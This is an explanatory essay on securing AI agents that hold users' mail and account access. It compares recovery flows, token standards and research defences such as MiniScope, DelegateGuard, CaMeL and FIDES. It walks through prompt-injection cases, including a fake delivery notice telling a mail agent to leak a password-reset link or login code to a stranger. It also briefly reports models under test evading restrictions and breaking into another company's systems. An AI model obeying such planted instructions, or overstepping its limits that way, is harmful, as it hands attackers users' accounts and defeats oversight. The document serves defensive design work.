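The usual way to stop people from misusing an agent's access is to let the agent act only with the requester's own rights. If Ruth is logged in and asks a shop's support agent about an order, the agent can use her session and see only her orders. This doesn't work for account recovery because the service doesn't yet know who the requester is.

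The rule requires that the person typing have permission to act on the account. But the service has only the identity that person claims, so anyone who types the right username passes the check. If the service instead treats the person as an anonymous visitor with no rights over any account, it refuses strangers but also legitimate customers such as Ruth.

Asking what a requester is entitled to cause, as Gallo does, partly solves the problem. Anyone may have a shop send a reset link to the address on file, as on an ordinary "forgotten password" page. At worst, a stranger can use this to send Ruth unwanted email, as happened in January. Anyone who wants the link sent elsewhere should first have to prove who they are. The service can enforce both rules without knowing who is in the chat.

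This works for Ruth as long as she can still read mail at the registered address. If she can't, the service has to judge from other evidence whether she owns the account, and people have deceived human staff making this judgment.

### The same trick on human help desks

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. A well-known case of attackers tricking human staff is the attack on the journalist Mat Honan, who described it in *Wired* in August 2012.

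The attackers first phoned Amazon as Honan and added a new credit card to his account, which required only his name, email address and billing address. They then called again, said they had lost access, and gave the new card's number as proof of identity. Amazon let them add a new email address to the account, and they had a password reset sent there. They found the last four digits of Honan's real card in the account. Apple's phone support accepted those digits and his billing address as proof that the caller was Honan and issued a temporary password, although the caller couldn't answer his security questions. The attackers used his Apple email to reset his Google password and then took over his Twitter account, which they wanted for its three-letter username. They also erased his phone, tablet and laptop.

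The Amazon step closely resembles the Instagram attack as shown in the hackers' video. In both, a stranger persuaded support to add his own email address to someone else's account, then received the password reset there. So replacing Meta's assistant with people wouldn't by itself have solved the problem. But Honan's attackers had to collect personal details and get through several phone calls, and another employee might have refused them. The Instagram method needed little more than a username and a VPN, and once it circulated on Telegram, many people could use it at the same time.

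### Separating the conversation from the reset

A safer design gives the model the conversation and gives a separate recovery service every decision that affects the account. The recovery service is deterministic, meaning that fixed code gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input and account record. For Ruth, a recovery would go like this:

1. Ruth tells the assistant that she can't log in and gives her username. The model asks what has happened and explains the steps.
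2. The model calls a recovery tool that takes the account name as its only input. The tool has no field for an email address.
3. The recovery service looks up the addresses and devices that Ruth registered earlier and picks one by a fixed rule.
4. It sends the reset there itself. The model receives a message that recovery has started, but not the code or link.
5. Ruth completes the reset on the service's own page, which also asks for her second factor if she has one.

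The Decoder's article found that a check of this kind was missing, namely a confirmation sent to the original address or to a device the user had already verified. TechJutsu's *Meta AI Breach Exposes a New Security Gap* (2026), a press release from a company that sells such a system, recommends verifying people through methods they have already registered, such as a security key or a prompt on their phone. It applies the rule to human staff as well, so that neither an employee nor a model can reset a password on the basis of a conversation alone. The company has a commercial interest in this advice, but following it would have stopped both Honan's attackers and the method in the Telegram video.

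With this separation, a stranger who fully controls the model's output can't redirect a reset. He can still make the service send Ruth messages she didn't ask for, but a limit on requests per account would restrict how many.

The separation must also cover changes to the addresses on an account. If the assistant can't choose where a reset goes but can still add an address, the stranger can ask it to add his. The recovery service then finds his address on file and correctly sends the reset there. Meta has promised to check the supplied address against existing account information, which would stop the attack as Meta describes it. But the check could pass if the assistant first linked the new address to the account, as in the video. A new address should therefore need approval through a method already registered on the account.

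Ordinary code can also be wrong, and Meta says that the Instagram bug was in ordinary code. But developers can test for that kind of bug much more easily than for a model's susceptibility to persuasion. They can submit an unregistered address, confirm that the service refuses it, and repeat the test after every software change.

The design also doesn't help if the wrong person can read the registered mailbox. A stranger who can use Ruth's mail agent to get text out of her inbox can get the reset email that the service sends her.

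The hardest cases involve customers who have lost every registered way to verify their identity. A service that always refuses them will permanently lock out some real owners. If it makes exceptions, it has to rely on evidence such as identity documents or a selfie video, which an impostor may be able to fake.

Suppose 10,000 people a month say they have lost every way into their accounts, and 200 of them are impostors. A check that accepts 95 percent of owners and 2 percent of impostors refuses 490 owners and gives away 4 accounts. A stricter check that accepts 80 percent of owners and 0.5 percent of impostors refuses 1,960 owners and gives away 1 account. The stricter check protects three more accounts but locks out 1,470 more owners. Because owners far outnumber impostors here, even a small loss of accuracy mostly affects owners. These numbers are invented, and a real service would also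 have to allow for impostors who try again after a refusal.

A service can send doubtful cases to human reviewers and send a warning to the old address before changing anything, which gives the real owner time to object. The wait is much worse for someone whose account has already been stolen. Instagram victims told 404 Media that they couldn't reach a human. According to The CyberSec Guru, as cited in The Decoder, Meta's manual review took days, and by then the thief had already resold the account.

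## Narrowing the access an agent is given

A recovery tool with no field for an email address applies least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, about two years before the accident at Tymshare. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) paraphrases it as accessing resources with only the privileges needed for the job.

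The hard part of narrowing an agent's access is knowing what job it will do. The Tymshare compiler had two jobs, writing statistics and writing debugging output, and its programmers knew both in advance. Ruth's agent gets a new job with every request, so developers tend to give it enough access for anything she might ask.

Ordinary software rarely achieves least privilege either. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8 percent of which had more privileges than they needed. In another study it cites, which tested 11 language models in 544 scenarios, six of the models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 percent of cases, although one with fewer privileges would have been enough. Removing a permission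 is therefore safer than relying on the model not to use it.

Surapani and colleagues would use least privilege to decide which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs a tool, what values go into the call, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. They also argue that researchers should judge such controls by more than the attacks they prevent, because a control can refuse legitimate actions, slow the agent down or bother the user with questions. The field has no agreed way of measuring these drawbacks.

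### Keeping mail away from the agent

The strictest measure for mail is to give the agent its own mailbox. Ruth sends it the messages she wants help with, or copies it into a conversation, and the agent has no token for her mailbox. A stranger who takes control of the agent can't read her old mail, and a password-reset link from her shop never reaches it. But the agent also can't summarize her week, find an old invoice or notice an urgent message she hasn't seen.

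Ordinary use can undo this separation. Ruth might use the agent's address to register for a newsletter or a travel site, and those accounts could then be recovered through the agent's mailbox. She might also forward a long conversation without noticing a login code near the bottom. A stranger who learns the address can still send instructions that may lead the agent to mislead Ruth or misuse its other tools.

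Ruth could give the agent more to work with by setting a rule in her mail account that automatically copies messages from her colleagues, or about one project, to the agent's mailbox. A password reset message from a service she has forgotten about would not match the rule, so it would not reach the agent. Mail from a new client would also be left out, though she may want the agent to handle it. The agent would reply from its own address unless she let it send from hers.

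The rules fail when they're too broad. If Ruth forwards everything from her shop so that the agent can track her orders, the agent may also get the shop's password-reset emails, if they come from the same address. A rule that matches only the sender's display name is easy to get around, since anyone can choose that name. And a stranger who takes over a colleague's account can send instructions from an approved address.

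A filtering gateway, which is a program between the mail service and the agent, comes closer to what people want from a mail agent. It holds the token for Ruth's mailbox, fetches her messages, and removes password resets, login codes and magic links before passing the rest to the model. The agent could then summarize nearly all of her mail. The gateway must run separately from the agent's other software and never expose the token to the agent, or the agent could bypass the filter. It must also filter search results, previews and subject lines, since some codes appear there.

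A gateway can withhold only what it recognises, so it might miss a password-reset message in another language, a code inside an image, or a link labelled only "continue". It will also hold back some harmless mail, such as an order confirmation with a six-digit number. Because it withholds codes, the agent can't help Ruth find one she is waiting for.

A low error rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because the stranger decides which services send her a reset. Suppose Ruth has 60 accounts that she can reset by email, and the gateway has a 2 percent chance of missing the message from any given service. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one service's message is

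1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70.

With a miss rate of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one miss is still about 6 percent. These numbers are invented, and real errors would not be independent because many services use similar wording. The stranger would also have to find the right service, and each attempt puts another unexpected message in Ruth's inbox. But the gateway has to work for every account that matters, including an old carrier account that can be used to get into others.

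A gateway could also delay each new email to the agent by an hour. Most login codes would expire before the agent saw them, whatever their wording. But password reset links that last a day would still work, and the agent couldn't handle urgent mail in time.

### Brokers that hold the tokens

A credential broker keeps long-lived tokens away from the agent but doesn't change what the agent can see in the mailbox. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman describes one such design, which he has proposed as an internet standard. One component decides whether to approve each request and has no access to credentials. A second component issues credentials only on signed approvals from the first.

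In Hartman's example, an agent that manages a company's cloud systems needs to read performance data, query a database, open a ticket and notify staff. Without a credential broker, it would hold four long-lived credentials at once. The broker instead has the agent prove its identity and describe the task, then issues a credential that can only read the performance data and expires after 60 seconds. The agent must ask again before querying the database. The broker approves low-risk requests automatically, sends moderate-risk ones to a person, and requires immediate human approval with a second authentication factor for high-risk ones. It also plants fake credentials that no legitimate task would use and cuts off any agent that tries one.

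Hartman argues that someone who hijacks the agent during those 60 seconds can't move on to the database, because the agent doesn't have that credential yet. This is true of a thief who has only copied the first credential. But a hijacked agent still has its valid identity and can request the next credential from the broker. If the broker classes the request as low-risk, it will grant the credential without asking anyone. Reading Ruth's mail would have to count as low-risk, or she would spend her day approving requests.

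Brokers are also attractive targets. According to Hartman, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a program that routes companies' requests to language models and holds their keys, in March 2026, and the theft affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. He blames the practice of storing many long-lived credentials in one place. His own design still has to store credentials somewhere. It separates approval from storage, which makes it harder to get a new credential issued improperly but would protect less against someone who copied the stored ones. Hartman describes the proposal as early-stage, and the article gives no test results.

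### What the token standards add

Four extensions to OAuth can make the token more precise. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, publishes them as numbered documents called RFCs.

The first, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets software exchange one token for another and covers both impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the new token makes the agent look like Ruth to the service that receives it. With delegation, the token names Ruth as the user and the agent as the "actor" working for her, so the mail service can tell them apart in its logs and apply different rules to each.

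The actor field is less useful when one agent passes work to another. A token can list the earlier actors, but Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking the list across successive exchanges. They propose six ways to do so. The draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses inconsistent naming. It would have every token separately identify the registered application, the person who authorised it and the actor now using it.

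MCP requires a client to name the service it wants a token for, following RFC 8707, *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig). If Ruth's agent mistakenly sends a malicious calendar server a token issued only for its mail gateway, that token won't work at her bank or anywhere else that checks where a token is meant to be used. But some authorisation servers ignore the service the client names, and the standard provides no way for the client to tell from the reply which restriction the server applied. The named resource is also usually a whole service, so the token may still give access to the entire mailbox.

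RFC 9396, *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, replaces a short scope label with a structured description of what the client wants to do. For a payment, this can include the amount and the recipient's account. For Ruth, it could be "read messages that arrived in this mailbox since Monday". A mail provider would have to define such a description and enforce it on every request. The Gmail and Outlook permissions described earlier have no field for dates or senders.

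RFC 9449 specifies proof of possession, one way of tying a token to its client's key. The agent's software signs a short statement with each request to show that it holds the key. *Delegation Without Trust* tested a broker that binds tokens in a similar way and found that a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's software identity. The protection therefore depends on keeping that identity secure.

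Suppose Ruth's mail provider supports all four. Her agent gets a token that names her as the user and the agent as the actor, is valid only at the mail service, covers only messages that arrived since Monday, works only with the agent's key, and expires in ten minutes. This is almost exactly the access the agent needs to summarize her week.

On Wednesday, the stranger asks Ruth's shop to reset her password and sends her the fake delivery notice. The reset email and the notice both arrive after Monday, so the token covers them. The notice contains instructions for the agent to copy the reset link into the address of another link in its summary, as the assistant did with security messages in the Shortwave tests. If the agent obeys and Ruth clicks that other link, the stranger gets the reset link, even though the mail service correctly checked the user, the actor, the dates and the key.

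The token still protected ten years of older mail. But the stranger could bring the secret within the token's limits by making the shop send it that week. A narrower token could exclude the reset email and still allow the full summary only if something first identified that email as different from the rest.

### MiniScope: working out the smallest permission

Choosing the right permission for each request is tedious for people, and a model that has read hostile text may choose badly. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, hand the choice to a conventional program that sits between the agent and the user's accounts. MiniScope holds the credentials and starts with no permissions granted. A request then goes through four steps:

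1. The agent submits a plan, which lists the tool calls it intends to make.
2. A solver finds the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan.
3. If the user hasn't granted those scopes, MiniScope asks her to allow them once, for this session or always, or to refuse.
4. MiniScope checks each tool call against what she has granted. If the call passes, it attaches her real credential and forwards the call.

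The solver compares scopes by the operations they permit. If one scope permits everything that another does and more, it counts as broader. Let xᵥ be 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The solver then minimises

Σ cost(v) · xᵥ,

on condition that the selected scopes cover every call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits. The solver has to search because many calls fit under several scopes. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 operations.

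Counting operations doesn't measure how sensitive the data is. Google Calendar has one scope for reading public events and another for reading events on calendars the user owns. MiniScope merges them because both permit the same operations, although the user's own events are likely to be more private. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two permissions can each be enough for a task and contain nothing unnecessary, even though neither includes the other. In such cases there isn't a single least privilege. MiniScope chooses between the permissions using a cost rule that a person had to select.

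Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on ten real applications, including Gmail, Outlook and Slack. They couldn't get real users' requests, so they had a language model write them. They compared the solver's choices with those of five language models from 2025 or earlier that had the same information. The three proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the solver's optimum 70 to 83 percent of the time, and the two open models found it 20 to 34 percent of the time. The optimum is defined by MiniScope's own rule, so the comparison measures consistency with that rule more than safety.

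The researchers also examined the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude used to reach other services in late 2025. Six of them requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but it requested permission for 50 operations, including changing and deleting mail, when it needed only 32. Claude's Gmail connector requested permission for only those 32. Either company may have changed its connectors since.

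MiniScope made requests take 1 to 6 percent longer. On the most complex requests, the agent needed about 5.2 seconds with MiniScope and 20.5 seconds when a language model chose the permissions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18 and 60 percent of requests required a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Real people may tire of the confirmations sooner, and someone who always selects "always allow" gives the agent permanent access to everything it has needed.

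MiniScope guarantees that no tool call runs without a permission the user has granted. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope asks the user for permission to send and delete. She didn't ask for a deletion, so she can refuse, but refusing also stops the reply until the agent makes a new plan. The evaluation measured permissions, delay and confirmations. It did not measure how many attacks succeeded or how many tasks the agent finished, so the case for MiniScope's security comes from its design.

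Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within a permission the user has already granted, and Ruth's case is one of these. Summarizing her week needs the ordinary read scope, so MiniScope would request the same access that her agent already has. It would still block attempts to send or delete mail, and would withhold access to her calendar and files until a request needed it.

### DelegateGuard: grants that can only shrink

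MiniScope deals with a single agent. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, consider what happens when one agent hands part of a task to another, as in the invoice case where a limit to reading disappeared along the way. DelegateGuard gives each agent a grant that specifies:

- who holds it and for what purpose;
- which labelled data the agent may handle;
- which operations it may perform;
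- where the data may go;
- how many more times the agent may delegate.

A program outside the model checks every tool call, message and memory write against the grant. An agent can give a sub-agent a grant only if every part of it stays within the agent's own. If L, O and S are the permitted data labels, operations and destinations, and d is the remaining number of delegations, then

L_child ⊆ L_parent, O_child ⊆ O_parent, S_child ⊆ S_parent and d_child < d_parent.

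This resembles Gallo's rule but also limits where data can be sent. Suppose a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent gives the formatting to a sub-agent that may return text only to the user. The contract contains an instruction to send the text to an outside web address. DelegateGuard blocks this because the address isn't in the sub-agent's grant, and the summary still goes to the user. If the user cancels the task, every grant derived from hers stops working, even if a sub-agent resumes later.

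The benchmark had five office tasks, including email triage, scheduling and code review. The researchers put hostile instructions into tool results, shared memory or messages between agents, for a total of 45 attacks. The instructions told an agent to send data out, create a broader grant or continue after a cancellation. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues rightly treat this result as a check that the code follows its own rules, since each attack attempted something the grant plainly excluded.

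They also compared several controls by running whole tasks with scripted agents. The fixed list in the table permits a set of destinations for each task, and the output monitor blocks any message that contains the secret.

| Control | Attacked tasks that leaked data | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor | 0% | 20% |
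| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

In a separate test with a live model, Qwen2.5-7B, leaks fell from 38 to 9 of 45 attacked runs, and the agents completed all 45 normal tasks. Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and it followed injected instructions nearly every time in an earlier part of the study. Current flagship models would probably follow such instructions less often, but DelegateGuard's decisions don't depend on which model made the request.

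A fixed list of permitted destinations prevented as many leaks as DelegateGuard. DelegateGuard also blocked ten other attempted actions that the list allowed. In five, an agent tried to act after the user had cancelled the task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination. A user who runs one agent and rarely cancels tasks would get much of the benefit from the simpler list.

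All nine leaks in the live test came from code review, where the agent's legitimate job is to post comments that outsiders can read. This type of control checks who is acting, for what purpose, with which labels and to which destination, but not the text. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any such control that allows a harmless comment must also allow one containing a secret if everything else is the same. Email to outsiders is the same kind of destination. If Ruth lets her agent reply to anyone who writes to her, the stranger is a permitted recipient.

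The first grant in the chain matters even more. When the researchers added one outside address to it for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, and the other 15 failed only because they relied on cancelled grants. Some grants that were too narrow, such as one that left out permission to transmit, blocked all 45 legitimate actions. In the prototype, the first grant comes from a template for each kind of task. A template for formatting a contract is easy to write, but an instruction like "reply where you can" could call for many different grants.

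The researchers also ran the checks over 517,401 real emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, without a wrong decision. This shows that the program can handle the volume, but not that it can recognise sensitive mail, because it relies on labels that the mail connector has already attached. To keep reset messages from an agent, DelegateGuard would first need a connector that labels them correctly, and that connector could make the same mistakes as a filtering gateway.

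### What current frameworks and standards lack

DelegateGuard and MiniScope are research prototypes, and *Delegation Without Trust* examines what developers get from existing tools. Dantuluri and Sundi, who wrote it, work for VotalAI, a company that sells a product for controlling agents. They assume that an attacker completely controls the model's output and ask whether the surrounding software still confines the agent. By their account, this requires software that can:

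- trace authority back to a person;
- narrow it at every handover;
- tie credentials to their holder;
- make credentials expire quickly;
- replace keys automatically;
- pass on revocations promptly;
- keep a record that nobody can secretly alter;
- make every decision outside the model.

They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of two other popular frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the July 2026 authorisation rules for MCP. By default, the three frameworks met none of the eight requirements. None of them is presented as an authorisation system, and a developer can add one. The result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit, which also covered LangGraph but otherwise examined different frameworks. MCP did better because it uses OAuth. Its tokens expire quickly and work only at the server they name, but nothing in MCP narrows authority when one agent passes work to another.

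No single standard among the nine reviewed met all eight requirements either. Token exchange can record who is acting for whom, proof of possession can tie a token to its holder, and some capability tokens let a holder add restrictions but never remove them. Nobody has yet standardised a way to combine these at every handover. The ratings depend on the paper's interpretation of the specifications, and the paper gives MCP two different ratings for key replacement, revocation and record-keeping.

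Many developers don't use the protection that already exists. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, which found that more than 40 percent offered their tools without authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that combines the missing parts. It rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed on a broad token. This difference is largely due to the test set-up, because each sub-agent was assigned few actions and the broker limited it to those. The tests used no live model and didn't measure how many real tasks would fail for lack of permission.

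The paper reports that the broker blocks the confused deputy, but this is true only for actions the agent has no permission to take. The broker would let Ruth's agent open her bank's message, because she has given the agent permission to read her mail.

### What banks and standards bodies have done

In October 2026 several large US financial companies restricted agents that log in with a customer's password. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* lists JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup as blocking them. Wells Fargo still allows them, but its terms from 24 November make the customer responsible for whatever the agent does. As with agents that use a logged-in browser, the bank can't tell the agent from the customer.

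JPMorgan and Citigroup still let customers share balances and similar data through approved services that can't move money. Schwab is developing read-only connections through MCP. MCP doesn't make a connection read-only by itself, so the limit would come from the permissions Schwab sets, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. With read-only access, customers can no longer have an agent pay a bill.

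Besides security, the banks feared that agents would automatically move customers' savings to accounts with better interest rates, according to National Law Review. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money through the agent activity that prompted the restrictions. The blocks wouldn't stop a stranger who gets a login code from Ruth's mail agent and enters it himself, because the bank would see an ordinary browser.

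Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that in November several large and mid-sized banks were restricting the credentials of their own agents, limiting how long the agents can work and keeping passwords out of their reach. The banks were reacting to the July incident in which OpenAI models under test got around their restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, a fuller version of the same report, adds that banks are studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials and are testing backup procedures for work such as fraud detection, in case they have to shut an agent down. The report relies mostly on unnamed sources and gives no figures for attacks prevented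 or work lost.

Microsoft (2026), which sells identity software, says that organisations are adopting agents faster than they are changing their identity and authorisation systems. Standards bodies are still at an early stage. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on agent identity. According to Hartman, the standards it listed for consideration included OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity. Hartman also counts three IETF working groups and more than 20 individual proposals on the subject. The drafts by Hartman, McGuinness, and Prasad and colleagues are individual proposals. Anyone can submit one, and it lapses after about six months unless somebody renews it or a working group adopts it. The first version of McGuinness's draft, from April, was due to expire on 1 November.

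## Limiting where text from an email can go and what it can trigger

Even the narrowest token in Ruth's case let the fake delivery notice and the genuine reset link reach the model together. A second family of designs is built on the assumption that the agent will read hostile text and may obey it, so these designs use conventional code to restrict what the text can cause. Most rely on information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and blocks it from reaching destinations that a policy forbids.

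### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives the content of an email or web page. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's output under a name, which the privileged model can use to have the output displayed without reading it.

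Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that researchers at Google DeepMind had found a flaw in this design that was new to him. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and a hostile line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model doesn't have access to the notes, so it sends the document to the attacker.

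DeepMind's own design, CaMeL, adds a check on the values. If the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in her latest email and remind him of a meeting, it works like this:

1. The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags the text with its source and with who may read it.
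3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address and records that it came from the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter runs a policy function that examines the call, its values and their tags. If the user's policy already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter refuses or asks the user.

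The CaMeL paper calls the tags "capabilities," but they only describe data. A capability in Hardy's sense carries the right to use something.

A hostile email can change the address in this example, but it can't add a step that opens the bank's message, because the program was written before the interpreter fetched the email. The same protection rules out some ordinary requests. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the privileged model can't plan a task when the untrusted text specifies the steps. If Ruth tells her agent to do whatever her landlord's email asks, the agent can't plan the task until something reads the email.

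### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the agent read such an email but restricts what it can do afterwards. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, every piece of data carries a label with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data, which for an email the software can infer from the sender and recipients. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is untrusted if either was, and

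readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Because a model draws on its whole input at once, FIDES gives anything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. To keep one stranger's email from making the whole conversation untrusted, FIDES replaces untrusted text with a placeholder. The planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, then has three options:

- pass the hidden text to a tool without reading it;
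- have an isolated model without tools summarize the text or extract something from it, and store the answer behind another placeholder;
- open the text, which makes the rest of the conversation untrusted.

The planner can also restrict the isolated model to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an email requests a meeting. The answer is still untrusted, but a single bit can hardly carry an instruction. An operator may decide the answer is safe enough to let the agent create a calendar entry.

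Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two rules:

1. A consequential call runs only if the decision to make it and all its values are trusted.
2. A call that sends data out runs only if every recipient is among the permitted readers of that data.

The operator can apply either rule or both, and can relax them for particular values. For instance, a messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message.

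### A login code and an instruction to send it

Suppose the operator applies both rules to Ruth's agent, and she asks it to go through her new mail and reply where it can. The planner has to open the messages to work out how to handle them. One is from her shop and contains a login code, which the stranger has just requested. The other is the stranger's delivery notice, in which he tells the agent to email him the latest login code.

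| Data or action | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Shop's email with the code | Untrusted | Ruth, shop |
| Stranger's delivery notice | Untrusted | Ruth, stranger |
| Conversation after the agent opens both | Untrusted | Ruth |
| Attempted call: email the code to the stranger | Untrusted | Ruth |

The call fails the first rule because the planner decided on it after reading untrusted text. It fails the second because the stranger isn't among the permitted readers. Ruth's token allows sending, but the agent's software refuses the call before it reaches the mail service. The planner receives notice that the policy blocked the call and can continue with the other messages.

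The protection in this trace depends on the email's address lines, so nothing had to recognise the login code. It works equally well for a code in an image or a message in another language. By contrast, the filtering gateway in the previous section had to identify security mail by its content, and DelegateGuard relied on a connector to label it.

On Thursday Ruth asks the agent to log her in to the shop. The agent requests a code and finds it in her email. The decision to log in is trusted because it follows from her request, and the address of the shop's website is trusted too. But the code is untrusted because it came from the body of an email, so the first rule blocks the call that would enter it, and Ruth has to copy the code herself. The second rule might also block the call, since the permitted reader is the shop's email address and the software may have no record that the website belongs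 to the same company.

The rules also block harmless replies. If Ruth's friend Tom emails her about dinner, the agent can't answer him after opening his email, because the conversation is now untrusted. So if Ruth asks the agent to reply to whatever emails it can, it can't send any replies unless she approves them.

Microsoft researchers Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) later used a looser version in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. A tool that sends data can run if the call satisfies either rule, and the operator decides which values must be trusted. The login could then go ahead, because Ruth chose the site before the agent read any mail. If the agent also handled each email in a separate conversation, it could answer Tom, who is a permitted reader of his own message. It could also answer the stranger, but that conversation wouldn't contain the shop's code. A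 reply to Tom that drew on Ruth's private calendar would still need her approval.

### How many tasks the agent can still finish

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It has 97 user tasks and places attacks in the data that the agent's tools return. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, they found that an ordinary agent without policy checks had carried out 152 of the attackers' instructions. FIDES carried out 21 without the checks and none with them.

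The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent finished when nobody was attacking it. The last row is a simple average of the four environments.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

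Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent with the same checks. But it completed 34 points fewer than the unprotected agent that a user might otherwise choose. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the placeholders better and raised the travel result from 41 to 68 percent. Both models are old now, and newer ones would probably lose fewer tasks through confusion, but they still couldn't complete the tasks that the policy forbids.

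In one failed office test, the user asked for a password-reset link from the mailbox. The planner couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones, so it didn't return the right link. Costa and colleagues suggest a planner that returns links only from trusted addresses.

Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest. But in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, and it finished only 18 of 48 runs with each of two models, about half as many as without its policy checks. The checks blocked every attack in the runs that completed.

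The choice of tasks may be part of the explanation. Costa and colleagues classify 44 percent of the banking tasks, but only 5 percent of the office tasks, as ones where the right steps depend on what the agent reads. Several banking tasks tell the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which these systems are designed to prevent. Ruth's weekly summary is much easier for these systems because the agent can plan it without opening a message.

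Kolluri and colleagues object that researchers usually measure the loss against an unprotected agent that never asks for approval, while many real products ask the user to approve every consequential step. An agent with labels needs approval only when a call breaks a rule. In their tests, even basic label checks cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks finished.

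Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES by telling the planner what the rules are. It can also ask the user to endorse an email, which makes the text trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving each job. Prudentia finished up to 9 percent more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. But an endorsement covers the whole email. If Ruth endorses one that contains an instruction in invisible text, as in the Shortwave attacks, that instruction becomes trusted too.

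### What origin and labels don't catch

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, which keeps label checks on but lets its plan endorse particular data. It finished about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without policy checks. Attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both times with the same task. The user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, which the agent carried out as the user had instructed.

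The same kind of case, or a similar one, arose in three other systems, and CaMeL's designers exclude this kind of case from the attacks they try to stop. Labels can show that an account number came from an invoice, but not whether the invoice is fraudulent. Removing Randori's ability to endorse data blocked the attack, but it also blocked the legitimate payment.

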